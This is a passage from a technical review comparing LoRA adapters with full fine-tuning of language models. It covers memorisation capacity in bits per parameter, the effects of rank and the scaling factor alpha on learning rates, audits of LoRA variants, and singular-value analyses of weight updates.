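Rank 256 tied with full fine-tuning, and the attention-only adapter did worst, behind even a rank-1 adapter on all layers. Unlike in the original experiments, adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters helped. These differences are tiny, though, and the test set had only 100 examples. According to the repository, different configurations were also ahead at different steps. Since rank 1 came within 0.0032 nats of full fine-tuning, the dataset was probably too small to exhaust the capacity of any of the adapters.

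Hugging Face's guide to *LoRA Without Regret* gives code for the supervised experiments, but it reports only one result, from a 500-step reinforcement learning run on a 3-billion-parameter model.

The larger study by O'Neill and colleagues, which found full fine-tuning slightly ahead in every comparison, also tested the effect of rank. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets of 5,000 examples. The final loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher with rank 8 than with rank 64, and 0.003 to 0.006 nats higher with rank 16. Doubling the rank from 64 to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats in three of the four cases and raised it slightly in the other. Extra rank thus stopped helping at a fairly low level, as the capacity account predicts for small datasets. But they used one learning rate for all ranks, which might have suited some ranks better than others.

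None of these checks tracks low-rank adapters long enough to reproduce the main finding, that adapters of different ranks diverge from the full fine-tuning curve at different points.

### Counting bits with random tokens

Loss curves show when an adapter starts to learn less effectively, but not how much it has stored by then. Ordinary text is a poor way to measure storage because a model can predict much of it without having seen it. For example, a model can complete "17 + 26 =" by adding the numbers, whether or not that sum was in the training data.

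Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. The team trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters from scratch, for a million steps each. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit rather than 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

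Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters in July 2026. Their measurement works as follows:

1. They built sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704.
2. They trained an adapter on a set of these sequences, with the base model frozen.
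3. They calculated how many bits the adapted model needs to encode each sequence, which is its total log loss in bits. If the model needs 304 bits for a sequence, the adapter has stored the other 400. If it needs more than 704, the sequence counts as zero.
4. They added up the stored bits and repeated the process with larger sets until the total stopped growing. The largest total is the adapter's capacity.

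In one case, a rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits after 128,000 steps, whether it trained on 2,048 sequences or 4,096. With 8,192 sequences, it stored 653,000, although the set contained 5.8 million bits. The adapters saved less than a quarter of a bit on each random sequence they had not trained on, so the measurement reflected storage almost entirely.

Their most thorough measurements used a tiny base model with 2.2 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia text. The table shows how many bits each method stored per trainable parameter.

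| Trained weights | Trainable parameters | Bits each after 16,000 steps | Bits each after 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights (full fine-tuning) | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
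| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

Full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. LoRA used its parameters 86% as efficiently as full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 61% as efficiently at rank 1. An adapter's total storage therefore grows slightly faster than its size. Between ranks 1 and 16, the number of parameters rose 16-fold and the storage about 23-fold.

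The team could only do shorter runs on larger models. Rank-1 adapters stored 2.53 bits per parameter on the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5 after 64,000 steps, and 2.00 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version after 16,000. Both figures were still rising. Adapters on three older Pythia models stored less, from 0.73 to 1.32 bits per parameter. Before an adapter can store anything measurable, it has to undo the base model's confident but wrong predictions about random tokens. The two smaller Pythia models had much more to undo than the Qwen models.

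### What affects an adapter's capacity

Adapters on MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of nearly equal size on attention layers. This fits the failures that Thinking Machines Lab saw with attention-only adapters, but training speed accounts for part of the difference. After 16,000 steps, the MLP adapter had stored 1.9 times as much, and the attention adapter partly caught up with further training. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the MLP adapter had stored more than four times as much after 16,000 steps. Attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

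Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, also found that attention weights can store a lot of information if training lasts long enough. They trained models from scratch on made-up biographies with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. Each biography held 47.6 bits of information, not counting the person's name. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even without any MLP layers. After 100 exposures, standard models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLP layers cut that by a factor of more than 1.5.

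Pretraining does not increase the amount of random data an adapter can store, even though it gives the adapter learned features to build on, as long as training can adjust the scale of the model's outputs. Tan and colleagues tested this by attaching the same rank-16 adapter to a frozen model with random weights. The adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the pretrained model. But the random model's outputs were so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%. When the team added one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained model with the same addition.

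The number of bits per parameter depends on what a model has to memorise and how it trains, so any calculation based on it is accurate only to within a factor of a few. With a similar method, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that memorised random labels.

### How much there is to learn

Comparing an adapter's capacity with a dataset also requires the dataset's size in bits, which Thinking Machines Lab estimates from the training loss. The estimate rests on a thought experiment in which a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a base model and the same training program, but only the sender has the dataset. The sender uses the model's predictions to compress the first batch, which takes as many bits as the model's total log loss on it. The receiver decodes the batch, and both then train on it, so their models remain identical.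 They repeat this for each remaining batch.

The receiver now has the whole dataset, and the number of bits sent equals the total log loss over the first epoch. That total is the most new information the dataset can contain, given the base model. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the loss is usually around one bit per token, so a dataset of 73 million tokens holds about 73 million bits.

This is an upper bound on what a model must learn, because fine-tuning requires much less than perfect memorisation of the data. Suppose a training problem is to work out how many eggs a farmer named Rosa has left after selling three baskets. The name, the eggs and the number of baskets are hard to predict, so they account for many of the bits, but they don't help the model solve the next problem. The useful part is the method of solution, which thousands of other examples repeat.

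An adapter too small to memorise a dataset can still learn a lot from it. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text, performance on unseen text began to improve only once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a model that can't memorise each example separately has to find what the examples share. Thinking Machines Lab's curves also suggest that an adapter can keep learning after it exhausts its capacity, since the low-rank adapters kept improving after they fell behind.

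One bit per token is a rough average. The test loss in mlsquare's experiment was 1.85 nats, or 2.7 bits, per token. Human-written answers are probably harder to predict than the GPT-written answers in many instruction sets.

### The count for Llama-2-7B

These figures let us check whether capacity explains the results of Biderman and colleagues. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. An adapter of rank r needs r numbers for every row and column of a matrix, or 78,080r per layer and about 2.5 million times r for the whole model.

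The next table converts this into storage at two rates. The first is 2 bits per parameter, roughly what Tan and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5, and the second is 3.4 bits, their best result for LoRA.

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Storage at 2 bits each | Storage at 3.4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits | 136 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits | 544 million bits |
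| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits | 2.2 billion bits |

At one bit per token, the instruction-tuning set for programming holds at most 73 million bits, and the one for mathematics holds at most 103 million. The 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining hold at most 20 billion bits.

In continued pretraining, even a rank-256 adapter is far too small to store all the training data. The 20 billion tokens of Python contain 9 to 16 times as many bits as the adapter can hold, and the 14.7 billion distinct tokens in the mathematics runs contain at least six times as many. At 3.95 bits each, the model's 6.7 billion weights could hold about 27 billion bits, but they already store what the model learned in pretraining.

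Based on this count, we would therefore expect LoRA to fall behind in continued pretraining, as it did, and the gap to widen as training goes on. At rank 256, the gap widened in mathematics, but in code it narrowed after 4 billion tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab's documentation offers a simpler but very rough rule that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens in the answers it trains on. For 20 billion tokens, an adapter for Llama-2-7B would need a rank of about 8,000. The model's matrices have a full rank of only 4,096, so no sensible adapter could satisfy the rule.

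For instruction tuning, the benchmark results so far are consistent with the storage count. A rank-256 adapter has more than ten times the storage the task needs, and it matched full fine-tuning on both datasets. A rank-16 adapter is close to its limit and fell behind on both.

### Falling behind with room to spare

The rank-64 adapter is the exception. It can store at least three times as many bits as the mathematics set contains and at least four times as many as the programming set, but it nearly matched full fine-tuning only on mathematics. After four epochs of training on code, it solved about 9 fewer HumanEval problems than full fine-tuning and 13 fewer than rank 256, though chance may account for part of the difference.

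The capacity explanation is hard to defend even under different assumptions. At 0.78 bits per parameter, a rank-64 adapter could still hold 125 million bits. At 2.7 bits per token, the programming set would contain 197 million bits, well below the adapter's 320 million. With both unfavourable figures, the adapter would be too small for the programming set, but it would also fall even further short of holding the mathematics set, on which it did well. Storage could explain both results only if a token of code contained much more new information than a token of mathematics. At 2 bits per parameter, the code would need more than 4.4 bits per token to fill the adapter.

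More likely, the adapter did not use all the capacity it had. Capacity is measured after extremely long training. Tan and colleagues trained the rank-16 adapter for 256,000 steps, or about 32,000 passes through 4,096 random sequences, while the code models were trained for four passes through their data. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored half as much per parameter when exposures fell from 1,000 to 100, and a few passes may leave an adapter much further from its limit. In that case, a higher rank might help by making the adapter learn faster rather than by adding capacity.

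Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, give a direct example of unused room. They trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to memorise text exactly, including lists of names and phone numbers. As the rank rose, the improvement in loss followed a power law:

ΔL = C · r^a · ℓ^(−b) + c

Here ΔL is the fall in loss, r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The loss falls more when the rank is higher and less when the text is longer.

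However, accuracy did not always follow the average loss. A model that always picks its most probable token is certain to pick the correct one if that token has a probability above one half. In some runs, the average loss was close to zero, but a few correct tokens stayed below that threshold, sometimes regardless of rank. One wrong token then changed the context for everything after it, and the rest of the sequence went wrong too.

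With ordinary training at rank 64, the Llama adapter recalled 59.3% of the phone-book entries perfectly. Xu and colleagues then changed the training objective to emphasize tokens still below the threshold, and an adapter of the same size on the same model recalled all the entries.

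## How much of the gap comes from the settings

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" has two versions, and low-rank adapters do much better in the second. After the first appeared in May 2024, Daniel Han and Damjan Kalajdzievski told the team that high-rank adapters need a larger scaling factor α. Biderman and colleagues thank both readers in the second version, which is the source of the scores given earlier.

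### Two versions of one trial

The table compares LoRA's best result, at rank 256, with full fine-tuning in each version. Scores are percentages on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. The row for continued pretraining on mathematics shows results at about 8 billion tokens, because Biderman and colleagues stopped there in the first version.

| Training | LoRA, first version | LoRA, final version | Full, first version | Full, final version |
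|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 17.5 | 22.4 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 40.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 18.7 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 23.8 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 62.2 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

LoRA's shortfall on code shrank from 8.8 points to 3.9 in continued pretraining, and from 9.0 points to zero in instruction tuning. Full fine-tuning scored the same on code in both versions, so the whole improvement came from LoRA.

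The team changed more than α between the versions:

- In the first version, α was 32 at every rank, except in continued pretraining on mathematics, where it was already twice the rank. The final version uses α = 2r throughout.
- The first adapters left out the gate matrix, one of the three MLP matrices in each layer of Llama 2. Including it makes an adapter 24% larger.
- In continued pretraining on code, the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, went from 500 batches to 1,000, and the cooldown became slightly shorter.
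- In continued pretraining on mathematics, the team went from 8.6 billion tokens to 20 billion, replaced separate runs with one long run and several cooldowns, and doubled the learning rate for full fine-tuning.
- For instruction tuning, the final version lists a lower learning rate for rank 256 than for ranks 16 and 64. The first version lists no rates by rank.
- The final version adds rank 64 and the Tülu-v2-mix runs, and drops some runs on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

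The team fixed α at 32, so the multiplier α/r fell from 2 at rank 16 to 0.125 at rank 256. This unintentional 16-fold reduction for the largest adapters made rank look unimportant. The first version of the paper recommends rank 16 and concludes that which matrices are adapted matters more than rank. The final version recommends rank 256 where memory allows, because ranks 16 to 64 tend to fall short on code.

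The larger α probably caused most of the improvement. When α and the learning rate were swept together for code instruction tuning at rank 256, α = 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate. In continued pretraining on mathematics, where α was already 2r, the revision barely changed the gap (4.2 points instead of 4.3), even though it added the gate matrix and changed the schedule there too. The evidence is weaker for continued pretraining on code, because neither version reports a run there that changed only α.

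Settings may also explain part of the remaining 3.9-point gap in that regime, where both methods used the same learning rate. According to the first version, that rate came from a sweep, but α was 32 at the time.

### The tenfold rule

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. In a two-epoch sweep at rank 64, Biderman and colleagues found that the best rates on code were 0.0005 for LoRA and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, and the best rates on mathematics were 0.0002 and 0.00001. They recommend setting LoRA's rate about ten times higher. Thinking Machines Lab found the same ratio, and He and colleagues put the usual range at 10 to 100 times. A trial that uses one rate for both methods will therefore tend to understate what LoRA can do.

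LoRA was also more sensitive to the learning rate. Its scores rose with the rate until training diverged, so the best rate was close to one that failed. No other rate in the sweep reached 90% of LoRA's best score, while for full fine-tuning, two other rates reached 90% of its best score on code and three did on mathematics.

However, the factor of ten depends on α. The sweep used α = 32, which the team later considered too low for rank 64. In the final rank-256 runs, which used α = 512, LoRA's learning rate on code was 0.0001, only twice the best rate for full fine-tuning in the sweep. On mathematics it was 0.00005, five times the rate for full fine-tuning.

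### How the best rate changes with rank

Changing the rank can also change the best learning rate, depending on how the multiplier changes with it. In the first training step, only B changes, and Adam moves each of its entries by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. BA is then a sum of r rank-one matrices, one for each row of A. The rows are random draws from the same distribution, so these matrices are all the same on average, and their sum grows in proportion to r. A multiplier proportional to 1/r cancels this growth, so the expected first change to W is the same at rank 4 as at rank 256, though it is noisier at rank 4. This would explain why Thinking Machines Lab saw nearly identical early learning curves at different ranks.

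Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extended the argument beyond the first step. Let m be the number that multiplies BA, η the learning rate and n the width of the layer. They prove that each step changes the adapter's output by an amount that grows like the larger of two quantities:

η · m · r  and  η² · m · r · n

This change should stay about the same size at every rank, because training becomes unstable if it grows and the model barely learns if it shrinks. Both quantities depend on the rank only through the product m · r. With m = α/r and a fixed α, that product equals α, so the best learning rate is the same at every rank. With a constant m, as in the rule α = 2r, η² · r has to stay constant, so the best learning rate falls as 1/√r and halves when the rank quadruples.

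| Starting values | Multiplier m | Best learning rate as rank grows |
|---|---|---|
| A random, B zero | constant | falls as 1/√r |
| A random, B zero | 1/√r | falls as 1/r^(1/4) |
| A random, B zero | 1/r | stays the same |
| B random, A zero | constant | stays the same |

Chen and colleagues checked these predictions on language, vision and image-generation models, trying learning rates spaced a factor of two apart. With a constant multiplier and random A, the best rate fell as the rank rose on most models, roughly as predicted. With the 1/r multiplier, the best rates for different ranks typically differed by at most a factor of two. Biderman and colleagues, who fixed the multiplier at 2, had to halve the learning rate at rank 256 to keep training stable, which also fits the theory.

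When B starts out random and A starts at zero, as in the last row of the table, the best learning rate in theory depends on the layer's width in the same way as the best rate for full fine-tuning. In the experiments, the two rates were nearly equal on most models. Someone can therefore search for a learning rate with LoRA, using less compute, and then use that rate for full fine-tuning. The result also means that LoRA does not inherently require a rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning does.

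The proofs assume a single adapted layer, a single training example, a simplified form of Adam, and a width and rank that both grow without limit. They also show that both starting points have a weakness, since each can concentrate learning in one matrix. With random A, updating A contributes less as the rank grows, so A acts increasingly like a fixed random filter and nearly all the learning happens in B. With random B, the learning happens mostly in A unless the rank is close to the width.

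### Signal and drift

If a low α only made the steps too small, a higher learning rate would make up for it. Biderman and colleagues found that it did not, because high rates made training unstable. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese retailer JD and two universities, offers an explanation. Suppose one step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA. The change to the weight matrix is then:

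(α/r)(BΔA + ΔBA) + (α/r)ΔBΔA

The team calls the first part the signal. For an ordinary gradient step, it never points in a direction that increases the loss. The second part, which they call the drift, exists only because LoRA multiplies two matrices that are both changing, and it may point in any direction.

With Adam, the entries of ΔA and ΔB are about as large as the learning rate η, so the signal is proportional to αη and the drift to αη². Suppose α/r is 1, A and B are single numbers both equal to 1, and a step adds 0.1 to each. The signal is 0.2 and the drift is 0.01, or 5% of the signal. Doubling the learning rate gives a signal of 0.4 and a drift of 0.04, or 10%. Doubling α instead also gives a signal of 0.4, but the drift is 0.02, which is still 5%.

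The JD team tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100,000-example subsets of instruction and reasoning data. As α rose, the best learning rate fell and the lowest loss improved, especially at high ranks. When the team started from α = 16 and the usual learning rate for full fine-tuning, raising α reached a lower loss than raising the learning rate could. These results support the practical claim more than the explanation, because the team did the theoretical analysis on a small network. The calculations require too much computation for a large language model.

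### How large α should be

The same theory explains why a small α requires a high learning rate. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and lower curvature allows larger steps. The JD team calculates that at the start of training, LoRA's total curvature is α²σ²/r times that of full fine-tuning, where σ² is the variance of the random numbers in A. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, a typical variance is 1/4,096. With α and r both at 16, LoRA's curvature is 1/256 that of full fine-tuning, so LoRA learns very slowly at a learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning.

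Setting the ratio to 1 gives α = √r/σ, or 64√r for this layer. In the experiments, the best α at the full fine-tuning learning rate also grew roughly with the square root of the rank, but was about 256√r. The team suggests the values differ because the formula matches total curvature, while stability depends on the steepest direction.

| Rule | α at rank 16 | α at rank 256 | Multiplier at rank 16 | Multiplier at rank 256 |
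|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 32 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 0.125 |
| α = r | 16 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 2r | 32 | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 256√r | 1,024 | 4,096 | 64 | 16 |

At rank 256, the last rule gives an α eight times the one Biderman and colleagues used in their final version. The JD team combined it with a learning rate of 0.00002, a fifth of the one Biderman and colleagues used for code instruction tuning. If the optimisers move each number by about the learning rate, the first step is therefore only about 1.6 times as large.

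The square-root law also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' theory, in which the best α at a fixed learning rate does not depend on the rank. The law implies an eightfold increase in α between ranks 4 and 256. With the 1/r multiplier, Chen and colleagues found that low ranks usually did best at slightly lower learning rates, but the best rates typically differed by no more than a factor of two. They attribute this difference to approximations that fail at small ranks. The exact relationship is therefore unsettled, and a formula for α is only a starting point for a search.

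### How close tuned LoRA comes

The JD team also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for one epoch on 100,000 examples each of mathematics and code. In this table, "default" means α = r and the learning rate for full fine-tuning. The tuned rows give the best result from a range of learning rates or a range of α values.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16, default | 31.5 | 16.0 |
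| LoRA, rank 16, tuned learning rate | 54.3 | 24.4 |
| LoRA, rank 16, tuned α | 55.3 | 28.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128, default | 40.3 | 20.1 |
| LoRA, rank 128, tuned learning rate | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128, tuned α | 60.0 | 33.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.3 | 32.3 |

At rank 128, the default settings leave LoRA 20 points behind full fine-tuning on GSM8K and 12 behind on HumanEval. Tuning α removes nearly all of the GSM8K gap and puts LoRA 1.2 points ahead on HumanEval, a lead of only two problems. Tuning the learning rate instead does almost as well on mathematics but 4.8 points worse on code, or about eight problems. With α set by the team's formula and no search, rank 128 reached 53.2% on GSM8K and 23.2% on HumanEval, well below either tuned result.

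This comparison favours LoRA. The full fine-tuning scores, like those for default LoRA, come from an earlier paper, and the JD team did not run a matching search for full fine-tuning. The tuned rows also report the best of several test scores, which biases them upwards. The improvement over default LoRA is too big for this bias to explain, but the tie with full fine-tuning is less certain.

### Variants said to close the gap

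Many researchers have tried to close the gap by changing LoRA itself. Some of the best-known variants work as follows:

- PiSSA starts A and B from the strongest directions in W, instead of from random numbers and zeros.
- DoRA splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction, and trains the two separately.
- LoRA-Pro adjusts the gradients of A and B so that the resulting change to W is as close as possible to a step of full fine-tuning.
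- RandLoRA reaches a high rank by training how to combine many fixed random low-rank matrices.
- GraLoRA divides W into blocks and gives each block its own small adapter, which raises the rank of the whole change.

According to *Learning Rate Matters*, the original papers reported accuracy gains of about 10% on GSM8K for PiSSA and 37.2% on common-sense reasoning for DoRA.

The four researchers then reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants to see how the settings were chosen. Of these, 54 came from major conferences and journals over three years, and 10 were influential or recent preprints. Forty-six of the papers reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one considered the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

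The team next tuned nine variants and plain LoRA in the same way, trying up to 16 learning rates for each. On mathematics with the 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, all ten methods finished within 0.84 percentage points of each other. In larger tests, the team compared plain LoRA and four variants on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. At rank 128, the spread was 0.4 to 1.8 points on mathematics and code.

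Their results for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model show how testing at a single learning rate can mislead. The scores are average accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests, at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| Best rate for each method | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.7 |

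PiSSA improves accuracy by half at the lowest of these learning rates but reduces it at 0.00063, so a paper that tested only one of them could report either a gain or a loss. On the Qwen3 model, PiSSA's starting point has about ten times the curvature of LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about ten times lower.

The JD team's results support the same conclusion. At rank 128 and the fixed low learning rate, PiSSA scored 51.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.3% for LoRA. But Kalajdzievski's earlier proposal, rsLoRA, scored 50.4%, and it differs from LoRA only in dividing by √r instead of r, which makes the multiplier about 11 times larger at this rank. Most of PiSSA's apparent advantage in this setting could therefore come from larger effective steps, and plain LoRA scored higher than both methods once it was tuned.

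Some variants may still improve on LoRA. The audit did not test LoRA-Pro, and it kept α equal to the rank throughout. The researchers note that LoRA-One, which uses the full gradient to choose its starting point, reported a gain of about 2% even after a thorough search of learning rates. In the survey by He and colleagues, the variant RaSA clearly beat LoRA's best score on a set of language-understanding tasks. RaSA shares part of its adapters between layers, which gives each matrix a higher effective rank.

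### Were GDLoRA's baselines tuned?

*Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) proposed GDLoRA, which, unlike most variants, also changes the base weights. At each step, it calculates the full gradient for W, removes everything that the adapter could express through a small change to A or B, and applies the rest directly to the base weights, without Adam's running averages. GDLoRA keeps most of LoRA's memory savings in training, using 21.6 GB where full fine-tuning used 61.8 GB, but it loses the small adapter file and the shared frozen base.

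The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on Math10K, a small set of word problems, and averaged the scores on six mathematics tests. Full fine-tuning scored 70.63%, LoRA at rank 8 scored 67.51% and GDLoRA scored 70.01%. On GSM8K alone, LoRA was only 1.4 points behind full fine-tuning.

Ouyang and colleagues varied the learning rate for GDLoRA's extra update to the base weights over a hundredfold range, but kept LoRA as a fixed baseline. The sweep shows that GDLoRA's lead does not depend on one particular value of that rate, but they did not test in it whether LoRA would score higher with a better learning rate, a larger α or a higher rank.

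In the same paper, rsLoRA scored 67.32% and PiSSA 67.80%, almost the same as LoRA. If LoRA's learning rate had been far too low, both should have beaten it easily, as they did in the JD team's fixed-rate comparison. So the baseline was probably not badly undertuned, and some of the 3.1-point gap may be real at rank 8. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, since even a small adapter should have room for what the model can learn from a dataset of this size. A sweep of LoRA's own settings, including higher ranks, would show how much of the gap remains after tuning.

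### Parity among variants is not parity with full fine-tuning

The main experiments in "Learning Rate Matters" leave out full fine-tuning, so all ten methods could be several points behind it. We would expect similar scores if the restriction on rank that most of them share sets the limit, but also if every method had learned all that the data could teach. Only a full fine-tuning run on the same data can distinguish these cases.

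In the JD team's trials, how much of the gap comes from the settings depends on the rank and the data. After the team tuned α on the 100,000 mathematics examples, LoRA at rank 16 was still 5 points behind full fine-tuning on GSM8K, while rank 128 was 0.4 points behind.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a much larger dataset of 350,000 long worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science. Full fine-tuning averaged 44.1% on five difficult tests. With α set by the square-root law, LoRA averaged 39.4% at rank 64 and 42.8% at rank 256. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, full fine-tuning scored 28.7%, while LoRA scored 19.8% at rank 64 and 26.7% at rank 256.

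Better settings helped here too. At rank 256, default LoRA averaged 38.2%, so the larger α removed about four-fifths of the gap. At rank 64, it removed about half, and a tenfold higher learning rate worked just as well. The settings in these runs were not thoroughly tuned, so part of the remaining difference may also be due to tuning. But a higher rank still helped under the better settings, as expected if the smaller adapter had too little capacity for this much material.

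## What the trained weights look like

Two models with the same benchmark score may have changed in very different ways. Researchers can examine the change by subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones. A small adapter could in principle reproduce the change from full fine-tuning if it involves only a few directions in each weight matrix, but if it involves hundreds, a rank-16 adapter has to change the weights differently to reach the same score.

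### Splitting a matrix into directions

Researchers usually analyze trained weights with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, like those that make up BA, and orders them by size. Each piece has an input direction and an output direction, called singular vectors, and a size, called its singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

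Suppose fine-tuning changes a tiny weight matrix by ΔW, which has two rows and two columns. It splits into two pieces:

| | First row | Second row | Singular value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW | 3, 0 | 4, 5 | | 100% |
| Larger piece | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Smaller piece | 1.5, −1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 2.24 | 10% |

The larger piece responds to inputs along (1, 1) and moves the output along (1, 3). The squared singular values are 45 and 5, and their sum, 50, equals the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Researchers call this total the variance. ΔW has rank 2, but a single direction explains 90% of its variance, so a rank-one adapter could copy most of it.

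### How many directions full fine-tuning uses

Biderman and colleagues applied this method to their full fine-tuning run on Python files. At eight points between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens, they subtracted the base Llama-2-7B weights from the trained weights and counted how many directions explained 90% of the variance in each difference. At the first checkpoint, the count was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it rose with further training. It was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. For one query matrix in layer 26, it was more than 1,500 out of a possible 4,096.

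This could explain why LoRA fell behind in continued pretraining, but a high count does not prove that the model needed so many directions. The same team points out that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum (the list of singular values). In a large square matrix of pure noise, explaining 90% of the variance takes about half the directions. If a useful change in only 20 directions made up half the variance of an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and noise made up the rest, the count would still be about 1,600. Adam probably adds some noise of this kind, because it takes full-sized steps even where the gradient carries little information.

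A good low-rank solution might also exist that full fine-tuning doesn't find, since nothing in the training favours low rank. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that reconstructing the weights may take a higher rank than doing the task. A direct test would be to keep only the 256 largest directions of the trained update and run HumanEval again.

On easier tasks, full fine-tuning can produce updates whose rank is hundreds of times higher than the task requires. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small model with matrices 768 numbers wide, on the sentence-comparison task MNLI. The updates from full fine-tuning had an effective rank, a measure based on how evenly the singular values are spread, of more than 400. Yet a rank-1 adapter reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning. This result may not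 carry over to programming.

Biderman and colleagues did not analyse instruction tuning. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in shorter supervised runs of 1,000 steps. They measured how widely the updates were spread using the participation ratio, which equals the number of directions in an update when all of them are the same size. The ratio was about 385 for Qwen and 345 for Llama. Pure noise in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would give about 2,000 or more, so these updates are more concentrated than noise but still spread over more directions than most adapters.

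Adapters often use fewer directions than their rank allows. In "Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank", Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping found that the stable rank of LoRA updates is often much lower than the rank the user chose. Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest direction, so ΔW in the example above has a stable rank of 50/45, or 1.1. The scaling factor α also affects how many directions an adapter uses. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave RoBERTa an adapter of rank 768, its effective rank stayed below 50 with α = 8 but was above 100 with α = 2r. A low α can therefore leave much of a large adapter unused, which fits the poor results for rank 256 in the first version of "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less".

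### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also compared the directions themselves. They found that LoRA often adds a large new direction that matches none of the base model's directions, and they call it an intruder dimension. They detect intruders as follows:

1. Calculate the singular vectors of a weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten vectors with the largest singular values in the fine-tuned matrix.
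3. Compare each one with every singular vector of the base matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

An intruder is a new combination of existing directions, since the singular vectors of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix span the whole space. Such a combination can still have low similarity to every one of them. An equal mixture of all 4,096, for example, has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, to each.

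The team studied RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, Llama-7B models trained to follow instructions, and the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues trained on code and mathematics. In Llama 2, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa, they appeared consistently up to rank 16 and were rare or absent at rank 64. When α was fixed at 8, however, they appeared at every rank. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder among the ten largest directions.

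The contrast is weaker for code. When the team looked at all the singular vectors instead of the top ten, LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruder dimensions after training on Magicoder's programming questions. The team suggests that moving from ordinary language to code requires a large change with either method.

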